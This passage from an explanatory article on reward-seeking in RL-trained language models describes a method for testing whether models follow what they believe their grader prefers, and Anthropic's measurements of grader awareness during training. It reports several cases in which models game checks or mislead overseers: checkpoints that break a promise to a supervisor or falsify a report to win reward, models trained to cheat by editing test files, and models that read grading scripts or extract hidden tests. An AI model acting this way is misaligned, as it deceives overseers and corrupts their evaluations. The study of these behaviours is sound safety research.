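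The 11% is probably too low. The same people gave both ratings, so a good overall impression could raise both. They may also have interpreted correctness broadly. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues put correctness and completeness on one scale, which covers both factual accuracy and everything the instruction requires. An annotator who likes long answers could record that preference as a judgment about completeness. In the later preference labels for HelpSteer2, annotators also often preferred one of two answers they had rated equally helpful.

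The five HelpSteer2 ratings (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) only partly explain the scores that reward models give. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six reward models and found that the ratings together accounted for 31% to 42% of the variance in reward among answers to the same prompt. This appears to be the published figure closest to the taste share, because it concerns graders that developers could use in RL and excludes differences between prompts.

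Some of the remaining 58% to 69% comes from imprecise human ratings rather than taste. The researchers estimate the ratings' reliability at about 0.73, where 1 would mean no random error. Dividing by 0.73 as a rough correction raises the explained share to between 42% and 58%, and leaves a similar range unexplained. Random variation in the reward can't account for the rest, because these reward models give the same answer the same score every time. But some of it could reflect errors that affected the reward model's score and that the annotators missed. The explained share also includes verbosity and complexity, which are often matters of taste.

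HelpSteer2 also has only two answers to each prompt, from a mixture of models. A direct measurement would need many answers from the model in training, scores from its actual grader, and a separate judgment of whether each answer is correct. No published study appears to combine all three for chat. LMArena has votes but no record of correctness, Movva and colleagues excluded the prompts where correctness is easiest to check, and *RM-Bench* has correctness labels, but only for answers that researchers rewrote to differ in style. Developers who train with reward models already have the answers and the scores, but they would still need to judge correctness. This is hardest on the open-ended prompts where taste matters most.

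## Experiments on whether models act on beliefs about the grader

A reward-seeking model gains an advantage from a grader's taste only if it has some idea of what the grader likes and acts on it. In July 2026, OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research published a method for testing whether models act on such beliefs. The method changes what a model believes about its grader and measures how the model's behavior changes.

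### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) trains two copies of the same model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, with prompts that mention neither preference.

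The documents imitate ordinary text, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts. One is a screencast script explaining that graders see list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, as a sign of expertise. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half about each authority. The documents describe only what the authorities like, because if they also described AI models adopting a style, a copy could just imitate those models.

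Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model may not believe the statement, or may recognize a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 decided that a conflict between the grader and the user was a test and sided with the user.

The grader gap is the difference between the two copies. For a style f, it is

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

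In both cases, the other authority's preference is the opposite of the grader's. If 90% of the first copy's programs use f and 30% of the second copy's do, the gap is 60 percentage points.

A simple model helps to interpret this number. Suppose a model follows the grader's preference with probability w, follows the other authority's with probability v, and otherwise writes what it would have written anyway. Its usual style affects both copies equally and cancels out, so

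grader gap = w − v

A gap of 60 points then means the model follows the grader at least 60% of the time. A gap of zero could mean the model ignores both authorities or follows them equally often.

The researchers added the opposing authority after simpler tests failed. In those tests, they trained models to please a particular authority, then used documents to change the models' beliefs about one authority at a time. Coding style shifted about as much whichever authority the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law favored list comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started writing comprehensions.

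An opposing preference rules out this kind of inference, including a helpful model's guess that the user shares the grader's taste.

### Coding style as taste without correctness

The main experiments used three choices that Python programmers often make: whether to build a list with a comprehension or a loop, whether to put text in single or double quotes, and whether to handle an error by catching it and returning a fallback value or by stopping immediately.

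The first two choices don't change what a program does. If neither the prompt nor the existing code indicates a preference, both options are equally correct, and any difference in reward between them comes entirely from the grader's preferences. A model that changes its style after learning those preferences can't be doing so to make the program work better. Error handling is less clear-cut, because the two programs behave differently when something goes wrong, and some tasks call for one approach.

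Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from an RL run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They used four authorities: the grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law that served as a control. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions, for a total of 144.

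They then averaged the results over 14 sets of programming tasks, using log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of raw percentages. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 90% counts the same as a rise from 90% to about 98.8%, so a style that a model already uses most of the time can still show a large effect.

The average gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoints, no matter which authority opposed the grader. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. RL apparently made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

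A similar pattern could appear if later checkpoints had absorbed every document better, because a small preference for the grader would grow while gaps that started near zero would stay there. The researchers examined this explanation separately, along with the possibility that longer reasoning gave later checkpoints more chances to remember the documents. They concluded that neither accounts for the increase.

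The growth was also uneven. It was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but mixed on longer programming exercises and on tasks that include an ethical dilemma. Ten of the 14 task sets place the programming inside a situation such as a request to falsify a compliance report. The researchers included them because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about what is being graded, so the average may overstate the effect on routine programming. They didn't test this expectation by making the same task more or less ambiguous, which would have helped show how models treat unclear prompts.

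A model can also follow the grader's preference without deciding to put it above anyone else's. In one example, a late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotes and used them throughout, but its reasoning never mentioned that OpenAI's leadership wanted double quotes. Part of a grader gap may therefore come from which preference the model remembers.

### When the grader rewards a broken promise

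The researchers then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards task completion at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other version reverses this.

In the test, a model needs a restricted file-editing tool to complete a programming task. To get access, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

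| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it saw the documents. Documents describing a grader that rewards completion hardly changed its behavior, perhaps because it already assumed this about the grader. The promise-breaking nearly stopped when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. In one transcript, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, considered whether the grader would pass an honest refusal, and decided to make the promise and break it.

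A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report, gave a similar result. The difference was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

Breaking a promise violates a clear requirement of the situation, unlike choosing a style of quotation marks. The honesty results therefore concern a grader that rewards the wrong behavior, which a developer could in principle fix. They show that models can follow the grader on more than harmless matters of style, but the style results are more relevant to tasks where no answer is wrong.

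### Checks on models with a known disposition

The researchers checked whether the grader gap measures what it should by applying the method to models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research had used RL to train two models on programming tasks that they could pass by editing the test files, and both learned to cheat this way. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, for comprehensions and loops on short Python problems.

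| Model | Before training to cheat | After training to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned test files or any other way of cheating, so training that rewarded one kind of cheating had made both models more responsive to a grader's preferences about something unrelated. The size of the change in each model fits Redwood Research's impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly than Kimi K2.5. The documents may also have affected Kimi K2.5 less because they were about OpenAI's grader, and Kimi K2.5 comes from another company.

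In the simple model above, an 86-point gap means gpt-oss-120b followed the grader in at least 86% of its programs. The gap was already 33 points before the training, so a model can favor the grader without being taught to cheat.

A second check was less successful. The researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version sided with the authority it had learned to please. The version trained to please the grader favored the grader over the user by 81 points. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please the user leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training and the original model's preference for the grader, since the training did move the model toward the user.

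Because of this result, a single model's grader gap is weaker evidence than a change in that gap from one version of the model to another. Some of the invented documents may be more believable than others, which could favor one authority in every test. But the o3 checkpoints all trained on the same documents, so a difference in believability is unlikely to explain why the gap grew.

The random error from retraining appears modest. When the researchers retrained a smaller model five times on different samples of the documents, the share of programs with comprehensions ranged from 82% to 86%. The samples overlapped heavily, though, so fully independent documents could produce more variation.

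### How often models register a grader during training

Models also form beliefs about graders during ordinary training. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's safety and abilities, Anthropic used a monitor that reads the model's internal activity. According to Højmark and colleagues, the monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes (single attempts at a training task), even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

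The 5% covers only awareness that the model didn't put into words, so it leaves out episodes in which the model wrote about its grader. Early versions of Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated in writing about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit. Anthropic judged that the tendency to reason about grading had only modest effects on behavior, but called it a trend worth watching.

A model that recognizes its work will be graded is also not necessarily seeking reward, because it may write what it would have written anyway. Højmark and colleagues make this distinction and treat Anthropic's figure only as related evidence.

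Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that grader awareness increased during training, was lower in deployment, and varied in frequency between groups of programming tasks. According to a summary of the card by Digital Applied (2026), in programming environments where the risk of cheating the grader was high, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness, and in 6% the model was trying to exploit the grader. These figures can't be compared directly with the 5% for Opus 4.8, because they cover only the environments where such behavior was most likely.

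What models write about graders is a poor substitute for these measurements. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, an early and a late o3 checkpoint mentioned the grader in a similar share of transcripts (30% to 32%), but they differed greatly in how much their behavior depended on what they believed the grader rewarded.

### Flexible pursuit or fixed habits

Some researchers think RL has taught these models to pursue whatever they believe the grader wants, and that the models will change their behavior when that belief changes. Others think most of the odd behavior users see is fixed habits that happened to earn reward in training. Evidence that a behavior no longer earns reward should change the behavior in the first case but not in the second. For example, a model that flatters users to win approval should stop when a user objects, while a model with a habit of flattery may agree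 with the objection and keep flattering.

The grader gap is strong evidence that flexible pursuit exists. Neither copy received any reward for its coding style, and both started with the same habits, so a fixed habit of writing loops can't explain why one moved toward comprehensions and the other away from them. Flexible pursuit also explains why o3 checkpoints searched for and read grading scripts, in up to a third of samples in some tests. During METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

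Fixed habits better explain mannerisms that persist after a user asks the model to stop, even when the model can say exactly why the user dislikes them. They also fit the experience of people who use these models for design discussions and other open-ended work and don't see them looking for a grader. A model that always looked for one would waste much of its effort in such conversations. However, this evidence is largely anecdotal, and other users report frequent cheating, especially on long autonomous tasks.

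The two accounts can both be right about different situations. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking relative to a kind of task, and suggest that a model might rely on rules of thumb in chat but reason about graders when a task resembles its RL training. The drop in grader awareness that Anthropic measured in deployment is consistent with this.

Some apparent habits may also depend on a sense of being graded. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Mythos 5's internal representation of a grader, the model communicated differently in programming tasks. If its style had been a fixed habit unrelated to the grader, the suppression should have made little difference.

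The two accounts predict different gains on unclear tasks. Suppose half of all graders prefer comprehensions, half prefer loops, and each task contains a clue about which kind of grader will score it. A model with a fixed habit will match the grader's preference half the time, while a model that reads the clue correctly in 80% of tasks will match it 80% of the time. If 90% of graders prefer comprehensions, a habit of writing comprehensions will match the grader 90% of the time, so knowing each grader's preference can add at most 10 percentage points.

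A helpful model would learn the same habit in training, so a reward-seeker can gain a lasting advantage only by pursuing reward flexibly. A model can sometimes rely on memory instead of a clue in the task, as when GPT-5.2 supplied a parameter in a Django task without being explicitly asked for it.

### From following a belief to earning a reward

The grader gap measures how strongly behavior responds to a belief that researchers have put into the model. It doesn't measure how much reward the model could gain by guessing a real grader's taste, because the preferences in the documents were invented and the researchers counted coding styles without rewarding them.

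The earlier formula for a reward-seeker's edge makes the missing quantity visible. The edge depends on q − p, where p is a helpful model's chance of making the grader's choice and q is the reward-seeker's. Suppose the reward-seeker correctly knows the grader's preference on a share k of unclear prompts, acts on that knowledge with probability w, and otherwise chooses as the helpful model does. Then

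q − p = k × w × (1 − p)

The grader gap is evidence about w but not about k, because the documents gave the model the knowledge that k describes. With p at 50% and w at 86%, the same gap is compatible with an advantage for the reward-seeker of 4 percentage points, if it knows the preference on 10% of unclear prompts, or 34 points, if it knows it on 80%. If the model's beliefs about its grader were wrong as often as right, acting on them would gain it nothing on a choice between two equally likely options.

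w could also be different on a real unclear prompt. In the experiment, following the grader means going against someone else's wishes. When a user has no opinion about quotation marks, a model can satisfy the grader without going against the user's wishes, so it might do so more readily. But the researchers found that models often failed to recall the documents in some of the more complex environments, and real tasks may be more complex still.

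A helpful model may also use knowledge of what graders like. In the early tests with a single authority, models treated one authority's preference as a clue to another's. If a helpful model assumes that users like what graders like, p rises along with q and the reward-seeker's advantage shrinks. The experiment rules this out by making the grader and the user disagree, but on an unclear prompt the model has no sign that they do.

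The closest evidence about reward itself comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. Højmark and colleagues report that suppressing the model's representation of the grader lowered the reward it earned in training. Thinking about the grader may therefore have helped the model earn reward. But suppressing a representation can disturb other abilities, and the reward depended on more than taste, so some of the drop in reward may have come from worse work.
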